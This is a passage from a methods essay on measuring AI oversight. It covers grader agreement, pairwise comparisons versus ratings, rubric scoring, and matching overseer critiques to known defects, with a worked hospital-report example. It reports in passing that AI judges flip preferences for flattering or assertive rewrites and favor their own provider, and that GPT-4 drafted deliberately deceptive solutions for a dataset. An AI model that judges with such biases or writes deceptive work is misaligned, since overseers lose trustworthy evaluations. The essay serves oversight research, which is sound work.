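Two graders who pick opposite winners score 0 for agreement, and they score 0.5 if one picks a winner and the other calls a tie. Professionals agreed with each other 70.8 percent of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 65.7 percent of the time. The measure doesn't correct for chance agreement, so two graders who always preferred the human's work would agree perfectly. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's.

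What does 71 percent say about a single grader? Assume that there are no ties, that one piece of work really is better, that every grader has the same chance p of choosing it in every comparison, and that graders err independently. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.708, which gives p ≈ 0.82

On these assumptions, each professional is right about 82 percent of the time and the automated grader about 74 percent. A majority of three professionals would be right 92 percent of the time. A perfect overseer would agree with any one professional 82 percent of the time, so some of an overseer's apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference grades.

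The 82 percent is an optimistic estimate, though, because some comparisons are surely easier than others. If graders were certain to be right on 42 percent of them and tossed a coin on the rest, they would also agree 71 percent of the time, but their accuracy would be only 71 percent. Shared errors would lower it further, since two experts fooled by the same attractive layout will agree with each other.

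### Noise and cost

The best evidence that comparisons are less noisy for human experts comes from Zhao and colleagues, who had 15 specialists judge the same paintings both ways. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. All five experts on a panel made the same choice on 42.4 percent of pairs, compared with 28.7 percent when the researchers derived choices from the ratings. The advantage persisted when they equalized the number of judgments.

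But the comparisons took about 108 expert-hours and the ratings about 7. One expert's comparisons took about seven hours and gave a ranking that correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts. Three experts' ratings took about an hour and a half in total and correlated at 0.91 with the full panel's ratings. These correlations are measured against different targets, and three experts tend to resemble a panel of five more than one expert does. Even so, an experimenter with a fixed budget might do better to hire more raters than to switch to pairwise comparisons.

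Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, found a smaller gain when they had the same professional translators judge in three ways. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| | Mark errors in one translation | Mark errors in two side by side | Only choose the better |
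|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Choosing the better of two translations without marking errors cost about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time, but barely improved agreement. The translators agreed most when they saw both versions and marked the errors. Similarly, *MENLO* (2025), which covers the quality of AI responses in 47 languages, found that AI judges graded more reliably when they saw two responses together and graded each. This may be a good compromise for long reports, because the experimenter learns from one reading which report is better and how good each one is.

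Experimenters often use AI judges as automated graders. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, both by scoring each answer separately from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. Separate scoring produced ties in 59.8 percent of pairs, and direct comparison in 3.9 percent. With ties counted as half right, direct comparison raised accuracy from 60.5 to 80.6 percent. On pairs that didn't tie, accuracy rose only from 75.2 to 81.1 percent, so most of the benefit came from breaking ties.

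*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) found a larger gap in a preregistered test with 300 situations and six candidate replies to each. Two AI judges' assessments correlated at 0.71 when they compared each reply with a human-written one, and at 0.36 when they scored each reply on its own. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 1.6 comparisons or seven separate scores per reply, according to the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how much averaging more judgments improves reliability.

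Other results are less favorable to comparisons. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models. Some agreed substantially better with experts when the researchers derived the models' choices from separate scores than when they asked the models to choose directly. On coherence, Qwen 2.5 72B had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.35 with derived choices and 0.25 with direct ones. However, the experts' choices also came from separate ratings, which may have favored that method. Outputs of similar quality are also hard to compare. In *Elo-Evolve* (2026), a paper on training models through pairwise contests, an AI judge was right on only 55.1 percent of pairs when the two outputs were one quality point apart.

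Low agreement can reflect differences in taste rather than careless grading. Hopkins and colleagues found that agreement among designers judging landing pages fell from 0.484 in the first stage to 0.293 in the second. By the final stage, every model made pages that worked, and designers increasingly explained their choices by personal taste. An overseer who disagrees with a split panel of experts isn't necessarily wrong.

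### Style, inconsistency and drift

Comparing two outputs side by side draws attention to every difference, including those that shouldn't affect the grade. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the answer an AI judge had rated lower and rewrote it to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. The judge's preference flipped in about 35 percent of cases when it compared the answers, and in 9 percent when it scored them separately. When two answers were equally good, the four AI judges tested gave them equal scores 85 to 93 percent of the time, but called a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of direct comparisons.

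Tripathi and colleagues also gave a more assertive tone to answers that broke their instructions. The judges' accuracy then fell sharply in comparisons but hardly changed in separate scoring. This suggests that separate scores don't resist style only because they are too coarse to register much, though that explanation would fit Landesberg's many ties. The judges were all open-weight models, and human experts may be harder to distract. In GDPval, though, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first largely because of its formatting and layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy.

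An experimenter can correct for some of this by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry model. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, did so for GPT-4's verdicts on a set of chatbot conversations. They estimated that GPT-4 gave models from its own provider an advantage of 0.41 on the scale of q, enough for such a model to beat an equally good rival 60 percent of the time. More comparisons by the same judge would make the result more precise but would not remove the bias.

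Comparisons can also contradict one another, as in the cycle among the three hospital reports. Ratings can't form cycles, though the same inconsistency may appear in them as noise. Zhao and colleagues found contradictory comparisons in 0.1 to 4.5 percent of each expert's triples of paintings, and Tripathi and colleagues found them in 7.6 and 10.8 percent of samples for two AI judges. These contradictions matter most when the experimenter saves money by comparing everything with one baseline, as in GDPval. *Investigating Non-Transitivity* found that changing the baseline model could change the ranking when the AI judges were inconsistent.

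A judge may answer differently when asked the same question again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI judges often reversed their choices between outputs they rated almost equally. Human experts sometimes change their choices too. Those in Zhao and colleagues' study made the same choice on 78 to 93 percent of repeated pairs, and raters in *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark of interactive scenes that coding agents build from videos, did so on 8 of 12.

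Ratings can also drift over longer periods. A grader who has just read 30 poor reports may give an ordinary one a 4 when they would have given it a 3 the week before. Comparisons should drift less, since the grader sees both reports at once and needn't remember what a 3 looks like. The repeats in these two studies came within a single round of grading, so they can't confirm this. An experimenter who grades over several weeks can check for drift by including the same few reports in every session.

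### What comparisons leave out

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores. Adding 10 to every q changes none of its predictions, so three excellent reports and three useless ones can have identical scores. Testing overseers on pairs has a similar problem. An overseer who would approve all three hospital reports could still pick the better of each pair and score 100 percent. This is a serious gap, because approving bad work is the error that matters most in oversight.

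Giving raters more answers to choose from when they compare pairs helps a little. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of speech systems for Indian languages, let raters answer "Both Good" or "Both Bad". These answers show whether the outputs were good or bad only if the analysis keeps them separate. *Video2World* lost this information when it measured agreement, because it counted "both poor" as a tie.

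A win rate counts every loss the same, regardless of the losing output's quality. Patwardhan and colleagues took the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a human professional's work and asked other professionals to rate how bad they were. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29 percent of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3 percent that were "catastrophic". In another 23 percent, the new grader thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's.

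### Using a few ratings to fix the level

Comparisons suit experiments meant to find the best of several outputs for the same task, especially when the differences are small. They also help when most outputs would get the top rating, a problem that *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) raises for rating systems. Ratings are better when the outputs answer different requests, when expert time is short, or when someone must decide whether a report is good enough to use. Most oversight experiments involve that decision, so they need at least some ratings.

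Zhao and colleagues combined the two. From each set of 50 paintings they chose three to six whose ratings the experts largely agreed on, at levels 2, 3 and 4. They used these to hold the pairwise scores in place and then converted every score to a grade with

grade = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(a·q + b)))

The ratings determine a and b. In the hospital example, the original report has a q of 0 and a rating of 2, and the better report has a q of 2.21 and a rating of 4, so a = 0.99 and b = −1.10. The patched report, with a q of 1.38, then gets a grade of 3.3 even though no one rated it. If the experts had rated the original report 1.5 and the better report 2.5, the patched report would have gotten a 2.0 from the same comparisons.

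For the paintings, Zhao and colleagues fitted the comparisons with both Elo and Davidson's method. The two methods produced almost the same order with or without the rated examples, but the examples cut the average difference between their grades from 0.28 to 0.16 points. The grades also depend on the experts' standards, so if the experts rate the examples too generously, every grade will be too high. With only two examples, as in the hospital case, one bad rating would distort the whole scale.

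The overseers also need to grade on the same scale as the experts. If C only picks the better report in each pair, its choices won't show that it would have given the leaking report a 3, however carefully the experts grade.

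## Writing a rubric that gives partial credit

An expert who rates the hospital report 2 out of 5 has weighed a leak against working code and clear charts, but a reader can't tell from the number how. A rubric makes the weighing explicit. Its author lists in advance what a good report should contain and avoid, and gives each item points. A grader then goes through the list.

### From criteria to a score

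Each item on the list is a criterion. Criteria for things the author wants carry positive points, and criteria for faults carry negative ones. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, give the usual formula:

score = total points of the criteria met / total of the positive points

Penalties can push a score below zero, and benchmarks usually count negative scores as zero. Doing this for every answer gives a harmful report the same score as a useless one, so some benchmarks do it only for the average score.

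HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI released in 2025, gives partial credit by adding or subtracting points for each criterion an answer meets. Physicians wrote 48,562 yes/no criteria for its 5,000 conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes examples in which an answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

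A short rubric for the hospital report might look like this.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the predictive model only on records not used to train it | 5 | No | 0 |
| Answers the question about patients returning within a month | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Checks whether patients with incomplete records differ from the rest | 3 | No | 0 |
| The program runs without errors | 2 | Yes | 2 |
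| Cites every data source | 1 | No | 0 |
| Describes a correlation as a cause | −3 | Yes | −3 |

The positive points add up to 15. The report earns 6 and loses 3, so it scores 3/15, or 20 percent. The patched report, which fixes only the leak, scores 8/15, or 53 percent. If the better report shares the remaining faults, it scores 11/15, or 73 percent. The experts ranked the three reports in the same order, rating them 2, 3 and 4.

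It helps to publish the points gained and lost as well as the total, a practice that *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes in a survey of rubrics. A report that earned 3 points and lost none could get the same 20 percent as one that earned more but had points deducted, and the two would need different fixes.

### How easy criteria raise the score

Suppose the experimenter adds five criteria worth 2 points each: the report has a title, a summary, section headings and at least one chart, and it names the hospital. All three reports meet them.

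| | Original | Patched | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short rubric | 20% | 53% | 73% |
| With five easy criteria | 52% | 72% | 84% |

The original report's score has more than doubled, although the report hasn't changed. The better report still scores higher, but its lead has shrunk from 53 points to 32. An overseer who gave the original 50 percent was 30 points too high under the short rubric and is now 2 points too low.

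This also happens in real benchmarks. In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (November 2026) tested AI agents on 200 professional tasks, averaging 71 criteria each, that involved blueprints, medical scans and other visual material. They separated the criteria that four earlier models had all reliably met from the rest.

| Model | Criteria that earlier models met | Remaining criteria | All criteria |
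|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 95.7% | 56.6% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96.4% | 54.3% | 71.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.8% | 53.0% | 71.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.2% | 50.2% | 69.3% |

The gap between the first and last model is 6.3 points on the harder criteria and 3.9 points on all criteria. Easy criteria are still useful for detecting a model that stops doing the basics, and reporting them separately keeps them from inflating the main score.

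### General or task-specific criteria

A general criterion such as "the analysis is sound" fits any report, but it leaves the grader to work out what soundness requires, and a grader who doesn't think of leakage will award the points. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, found that writing a rubric for the particular task was the most effective way to improve agreement between automated and human graders. A model solution alone may not be enough for human graders. In one German mock exam, 15 or 16 people marked each script using a model solution but no point scheme, and the highest and lowest marks for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale that goes up to 18.

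*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a contrary result. When automated graders had an official answer, removing the criteria and levels barely changed their reliability (0.880 with them, 0.888 without). Automated graders may need less guidance than people, or the official answer may already contain the task-specific information they need. Neither explanation helps much with the hospital report, which has no official answer and could be written well in many different ways.

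Task-specific criteria take a lot of expert time. Each MKA task took an expert three to eight hours, including the time to solve it. HealthBench uses both shared and task-specific criteria, reusing 34 across many conversations and applying each of the others to only one.

### Yes/no or graded criteria

A rubric can give partial credit even if every criterion is all or nothing, because a report can meet some criteria and miss others. Graders seem to find this easier than awarding partial credit within a criterion. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of AI-written research reports, agreement between human and automated graders had a macro-F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 with yes/no criteria and 0.53 to 0.57 with a third, in-between grade. Some of that drop is expected, because three grades allow more ways to disagree than two.

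*RubricsTree* (2026) reports an even larger difference for health advice. Agreement with medical experts rose from 0.43 with holistic scores to 0.79 with small yes/no criteria, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance as Krippendorff's alpha does. But the two scores came from different grading systems, so the yes/no format may not explain the whole gain.

A rubric's author can split a criterion to draw finer distinctions. The one on incomplete records could become 1 point for reporting how many patients the program dropped and 2 points for checking whether they differ from the rest. Dixit and Hosseini measured how much splitting criteria changes scores on a benchmark of 525 clinical conversations. Some of the benchmark's criteria gave full points for "at least one of the following" and others only for "all of the following". Dixit and Hosseini split each such criterion, worth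 P points, into N separate ones worth P/N each, and had the same automated grader mark the same answers again.

Splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points in the conversations that had them, since an answer with one item out of four now got a quarter of the points. Splitting the "all" criteria raised scores by 19 points. When Dixit and Hosseini split both kinds across the whole benchmark and used the same grader for all six models, scores fell by only 0.6 to 2.9 points and the ranking didn't change. Splitting isn't always right because, as they point out, whoever wrote the criterion may have meant that any one item was enough.

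### Charging for a fault only once

The leak of test records makes the headline accuracy too high, which makes the report's conclusion too optimistic. If the rubric had separate criteria for the leak, the accuracy and the conclusion, the report would lose points three times for one mistake. Similarly, a rubric that rewards keeping the test records separate and also penalizes leaking them counts the same mistake twice.

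Under German examination law, as Nagl describes it, examiners may not penalize an error again when later reasoning is wrong only because of that error. In Nagl's proposed grading system, the grader judges later steps against what the candidate had already decided. For the hospital report, the last criterion would become "the conclusion follows from the accuracy reported". The rubric's author could still penalize the report for not questioning an implausibly good result, since noticing that is a separate skill.

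Singh and colleagues recorded which MKA criteria depend on other criteria, and 29.5 percent do. Their score doesn't account for these dependencies, so an agent can lose points several times for one misread measurement. They kept the information so that others can calculate a score that does.

Overlaps are easier to fix before grading starts. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), which derives criteria from experts' comments on drafts, merges two criteria if they differ only in wording and keeps them apart if they reflect different concerns.

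### Criteria for what must be absent

Negative criteria easily confuse graders. "Met" means that the fault is present, so a good report should not meet them. The grading instructions in *RubricHub* (2026) give the example of a chatbot that correctly says smoking is bad for you. It does not meet the criterion "fails to give the user accurate information", so it loses no points.

A rubric can also give points for avoiding the fault, as *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) does. If the hospital rubric gave 3 points for not describing a correlation as a cause, instead of taking 3 away for doing so, the maximum would be 18 and the original report would score 6/18, or 33 percent. A blank page would score 3/18, or 17 percent, for making no false claims, whereas it scores zero with the penalty.

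Checking that something is absent from a report takes more work than checking that it is present. A grader can stop reading after finding a citation, but has to read the whole report to confirm that it never presents a correlation as a cause. The instructions in *Eat Your Precision* (2026) therefore require the grader to record what it looked for and what it found.

Even then, graders miss many faults. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) took the work of AI research agents, planted a fault in one place, and had 14 automated graders score both the original and the faulty version. The best graders scored the faulty version lower only 46 to 55 percent of the time, depending on where the fault was. Judging one short passage at a time worked better than judging the whole work at once.

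Without penalties, a longer answer can only gain, because every extra paragraph is another chance to meet a criterion. Penalties don't fully solve this. Around 30 percent of the HealthBench criteria that Agnoli and colleagues used are negative, yet *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) found that longer answers still scored higher. Medical training raised one model's score by 10 points but also made its answers much longer. Adjusting for length reduced the gain to 4.6 points.

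### Who writes the criteria

Whoever writes the rubric needs to know the subject. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) gives an example in which a model wrote an investor pitch for a private tutoring company in China, of a kind the government had banned in 2021. Using a checklist made for that writing task, two automated graders gave the pitch 9.3 and 9.9 out of 10. The researchers then had each grader set out what it knew about the field and write its own rubric. The first lowered its score to 6.5 because of the ban, but the second still gave 9.9.

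Experts are the safest choice, but one expert can overlook things. For MKA, a second professional in the same job reviewed every task. *ConRub-Med* (2026) used a consensus method to generate medical criteria. Two medical experts found these criteria more clinically relevant than those from a single generator, though the test covered only 17 questions.

*FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, tests each rubric before using it. Every explicit requirement in the task must have a criterion, and the criteria should overlap little. The rubric must also give different scores to work known to differ in quality. Two graders then mark the same work independently, and the developers rewrite or remove any criteria the graders disagree on. Removing a criterion is risky, though. If graders disagreed about whether the hospital report leaked records, dropping that criterion would improve agreement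 but make the rubric much worse.

### How well graders agree on HealthBench

OpenAI compared HealthBench's automated grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians on 29,511 cases. In each case, the grader decides whether one response meets one criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts, usually two per case, and that GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709.

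Physicians compared with one another score no higher than model graders do. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues repeated the check in 2026 with another model, Gemma-4-31B, as the grader. The model scored 0.698, and physicians scored 0.672 when compared with colleagues who had judged the same case. On a sample of 3,000, Agnoli and colleagues got 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for physicians.

These figures reflect real disagreement among the physicians, who split on 22.5 percent of cases. They marked 77 percent of criteria as met, so two physicians would agree about 65 percent of the time by chance. They agreed about 78 percent of the time, for a kappa of only about 0.38. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in strictness between physicians explained little of the variation in verdicts, and that most splits were over borderline answers. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a conversation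 more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. An experimenter can therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by giving graders fuller information.

However, the check covers only the 34 reused criteria, and most of HealthBench's criteria apply to a single conversation. OpenAI had reported a score of 53.0 percent for gpt-oss-120b with GPT-4.1 as the grader. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues graded answers from the same model, Gemma gave 59.9 percent and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave 69.3 percent. On the reused criteria alone, though, Gemma was 6.4 points stricter than GPT-4.1. A grader can match physicians on the criteria they checked and still give overall scores quite different from another grader's, so an experiment should use the same grader throughout.

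### Agreeing on verdicts but not on criteria

Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) had people write their own criteria in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, whereas everyone in HealthBench's check judged the same ones. Their benchmark, BusinessCaseBench, has 615 questions from business-school cases. A model turned each instructor's solution into a checklist of equally weighted yes/no criteria. Three leading models met 82 to 88 percent of the criteria on average, but met all of them on only 32 to 50 percent of questions.

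To check the automated rubrics, three people with experience grading business cases each read the question and the instructor's solution and wrote their own rubric. They then used it to grade a model's answer before seeing the automated rubric or score. On the ten answers that all three graded, their rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria and differed by 3.6 on average. Human and automated scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 and were within ten points of each other 40 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for two people's scores. One answer's score ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on whose rubric was used.

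Ten answers are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and differences in strictness could also have lowered it. The difference of 3.6 compares only the number of criteria, and two rubrics of equal length could have little in common. Even so, the graders called all the automated rubrics acceptable or mainly acceptable, and in 96 percent of comparisons they judged the automated rubric to be closely aligned with their own or different but still valid.

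MKA appears to show the opposite. Three experts independently graded each of 50 pieces of work, and they agreed on 99.8 percent of criterion verdicts. The automated grader agreed with them 96.2 percent of the time. But they all used one rubric, whose criteria included the expected value and how far an answer could depart from it, and the researchers tested only the criteria with higher weights. Criteria that call for judgment are harder to agree on. In *Autorubric* (2026), graders disagreed on 28 percent of verdicts about critical analysis and 22 percent about whether an answer mentioned something.

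MKA's experts agreed on whether the work met criteria they had been given, while BusinessCaseBench's graders disagreed about which criteria to use. Graders can agree almost perfectly on whether work meets criteria that experts dispute. Dixit and Hosseini found both patterns in the same automated graders, whose kappa was 0.74 to 0.88 on whether answers met the criteria but only 0.08 to 0.30 on which criteria were faulty. Similarly, when Song, Zheng and Xu let three automated graders write their own rubrics, the correlation between the graders' scores was only about 0.24. Giving the graders the same five headings, such as content and style, restored 62 percent of the usual agreement.

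High agreement between graders shows that a rubric is clear, but not that it covers what matters. To test coverage, an experimenter can ask a second group of experts to write a rubric without seeing the first, then grade the same outputs with both. If the two rubrics rank the outputs differently, the choice of rubric is affecting the result.

### When an overseer finds something the rubric omits

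Suppose overseer B reads the patched report and notices that the program counts patients who died at home within the month as patients who did not return. This is serious because the predictive model may rate the sickest patients as low-risk. Nobody had thought of this problem when writing the rubric. B gives the report 40 percent, and another overseer, who missed the problem, gives it 53 percent.

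| | Reference grade | B's error | Other overseer's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short rubric | 53% | 13 points | 0 points |
| With a 4-point criterion on deaths | 42% | 2 points | 11 points |

Under the short rubric, B looks worse because it noticed more. Adding graders wouldn't help, because they would all give the report 8 of 15 points. This penalty matters a great deal in oversight experiments, since a good protocol should help overseers find problems that others have missed.

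The experimenter should collect such points and ask experts to rule on them without knowing which overseer or protocol they came from. If the experts accept a point, the experimenter adds a criterion, regrades every report and rescores every overseer. If the experts can't agree, the experimenter can publish the results with and without the new criterion. The experimenter should search the critiques from every protocol equally thoroughly. Otherwise the revised rubric will favor the protocol whose critiques they read most closely.

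## Checking an overseer's critique against a list of known defects

Overseer B's point about patients who died at home would appear in B's critique. To score critiques, the experimenter needs a list of the report's known defects and a rule for deciding which of them the overseer identified in each critique.

### Where the list comes from

An experimenter can plant defects in sound work, collect the defects that reviewers find in real work, or pool the findings of several inspectors.

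Planting defects gives the clearest record, because whoever inserts a defect knows where it is and why it is wrong. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) automated this for machine learning papers accepted at a major conference. Either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT 5 listed each paper's main claims and edited the text so that one claim no longer held. Fresh copies of the same model then removed errors that looked too easy and searched the altered papers for those that remained. The researchers discarded any error the model found. About 32 percent of Gemini's errors and 5 percent of GPT 5's passed every step. The benchmark has 713 altered papers with one planted error each. The researchers checked 118 errors by hand and judged 110 to be valid. The other eight only restated an assumption, a simplification or a limitation of the paper.

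Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, built five datasets for oversight experiments, some with planted flaws and some with models' own mistakes.

| Dataset | Contents | Source of the flaws | Expert check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions, mainly in mathematics and science | GPT-4 planted an error in each solution | The researchers reviewed and revised each one |
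| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes | Two clinicians assessed each answer |
| CELS | 452 arguments on law, surgery and Lojban | Models' own mistakes while arguing for opposite answers | At least two experts reviewed every sentence |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 graduate-level science questions | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and experts revised most of them | Experts marked the first wrong step |
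| Python650 | 648 programming problems | GPT-4 planted bugs in half of the programs | Two programmers assessed each program and the arguments about it |

Natural flaws are more realistic, but someone has to notice them. The researchers flagged 97 of the 319 medical questions as unreliable because neither clinician chose the official answer.

Pooling helps because inspectors notice different things. Campos, Marques and Nakamura (2025), in *Will AI also replace inspectors?*, had four usability specialists and two AI models inspect the same software prototype. The models reported many new defects, along with more false and repeated ones. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7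 percent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

Recall on a pooled list is only the share of the pooled defects that an overseer finds. An overseer whose findings went into the pool also has an advantage over one whose findings didn't, so either all or none of the overseers being tested should contribute.

### Deciding whether a claim matches a defect

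The experimenter first splits each critique into single claims. "The accuracy is too high and the charts are hard to read" contains two claims. "The accuracy is too high because test records leaked into the training data" counts as one, since the second half explains the first.

A claim can match a defect by identifying its location, cause or consequence. Here are four things an overseer might write about the leak in the hospital report.

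| Claim | Place | Cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The section on testing is weak | Yes | No | No |
| The headline accuracy is too high to be true | No | No | Yes |
| The program tests on records it also trained on | Yes | Yes | No |
| The program tests on records it also trained on, which inflates the headline accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*FLAWS* matches a model's critique to a known error by location. The model gets credit if any excerpt it returns is similar enough to the erroneous text, or if an automated grader judges that the two correspond. This rule gave the same result as human annotators in 246 of the 253 cases where the annotators agreed with each other. But a model gets full credit even if it highlights the right sentence for the wrong reason.

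*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, under which the comment must quote the altered passage and an automated grader must judge that the explanation identifies the same error. *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models object to flawed inputs, gives 2 points for identifying the root cause, 1 for a relevant explanation that misses it, and 0 for an unrelated one. Its automated grades matched human grades 78 percent of the time.

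Most oversight experiments should give full credit only when the critique identifies the cause of the defect. An overseer who finds the accuracy suspicious has given the hospital a good reason to investigate, which may deserve half credit, but hasn't found the leak.

*FindTheFlaws* shows that even experts have difficulty describing the same flaw as the reference annotation. The table compares how often they did so with how often they correctly judged whether something was flawed. The surgery figures are for a majority vote of three clinicians.

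| Dataset | Right verdict, all items | Same flaw, flawed items only |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 57.7% | 34.4% |
| Arguments about programs | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Law | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| Lojban | 92.3% | 86.7% |
| Surgery | 91.1% | 84.6% |

Some of the low figures are probably due to the references rather than the experts. A bad medical answer can have several faults, but Recchia and colleagues used only the primary annotator's description as the reference for each answer, so an expert who described a different real fault would have scored nothing.

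The hardest items were arguments that reached the right conclusion about a program but misdescribed its bug, so an experimenter who checked only the conclusion would accept them all. Experts identified what was wrong with these arguments only 26.4 percent of the time.

Each claim should also match at most one defect, and each defect should count only once, as in Song's experiment. Otherwise, "the analysis is careless" could match all six defects in the hospital report, and an overseer could score four hits by mentioning the leak four times. It's simplest to merge repeated claims before counting and report the number of repeats separately, since they still take up the reader's time.

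Finally, experts sort the unmatched claims into real but unlisted, trivial, and false, again without knowing their source. They shouldn't assume that a claim is false because people disliked it. Nguyen and colleagues put an AI paper-reviewing tool online, and users disliked 283 of its comments. A model sorted these by the likely reason for the dislike, and the researchers checked a sample. The model labeled 109 as false and 49 as trivial, but 63 as correct points that the paper's author had dismissed.

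### Precision, recall and F-beta

Once the claims are matched, two fractions describe the critique:

precision = claims that match a listed defect / all claims

recall = listed defects found / all listed defects

F-beta combines them:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, the Fβ score is F1, which weights precision and recall equally. A β of 2 gives more weight to recall, and a β of 0.5 gives more to precision.

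Suppose overseer A, who rated the hospital report 4, makes eight claims about it and finds both major defects and all three minor ones. B, who rated it 2, makes three claims and finds the critical defect, which is the leak, and one major defect.

| | Claims | Defects found | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 8 | 5 of 6 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
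| Overseer B | 3 | 2 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

A scores higher for any β above about 0.24, so no ordinary choice of β would put B ahead. But A missed the leak, and these formulas give the leak the same weight as a mislabeled axis. Fixing that requires severity weights.

The experiment should also include some reports with no known defects. Recall is undefined for these, but they show whether an overseer complains about everything.

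### When a real defect is missing from the list

Suppose B's third claim is the one about patients who died at home. It isn't on the list, so the table above counts it as a mistake. If the experts agree that it is a real defect, the experimenter can leave the claim out of the count or add the defect to the list.

| B's third claim | A: precision, recall | A: F1 | B: precision, recall | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
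| Counted as false | 0.63, 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Left out of the count | 0.63, 0.83 | 0.71 | 1.00, 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Added to the list | 0.63, 0.71 | 0.67 | 1.00, 0.43 | 0.60 |

Adding one missing defect to the list cuts A's lead in F1 from 0.27 to 0.07. As with a missing rubric criterion, it's best to add the defect, but only after checking A's three unmatched claims just as carefully.

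Many researchers avoid this work by reporting only recall. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of AI code review, gives no precision figures because a comment outside its reference list may still be valid. Nguyen and colleagues do the same for papers. Reporting only recall is better than counting every unmatched claim as false, but it doesn't measure how many of a critique's claims are correct, which also affects how useful the critique is.

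Experts can also estimate precision without a list by judging a sample of claims directly. For *CodeReviewBench* (2026), they judged 150 comments from 11 AI code-review tools and found that 91, or 61 percent, described real issues. They didn't review the code independently, so the 61 percent figure doesn't measure how many issues the tools missed.

Checking whether developers act on a comment is a substitute that takes less work. Across the 11 tools, the experts' accuracy ratings and an automated measure of developers' actions had a rank correlation of 0.69. Only changes to the work should count as acting on a comment. Nguyen and colleagues' tool had a button for marking comments as resolved, and users clicked it for 41 percent of the comments they disliked but 24 percent of those they liked. Some were apparently using it to dismiss comments.

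### CriticGPT

OpenAI's early research on AI critiques used both natural and planted defects. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticize summaries of short texts. People who saw the models' critiques reported about 50 percent more flaws than people who didn't. Nobody had a complete list of the flaws, so this figure doesn't measure recall. The researchers also had people write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a known flaw, and assisted reviewers found that flaw 50 percent more often.

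Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to code. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, on contractors' ratings of critiques. For most of the training data, a contractor first inserted a subtle bug into a program written by ChatGPT and described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractor was also asked to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

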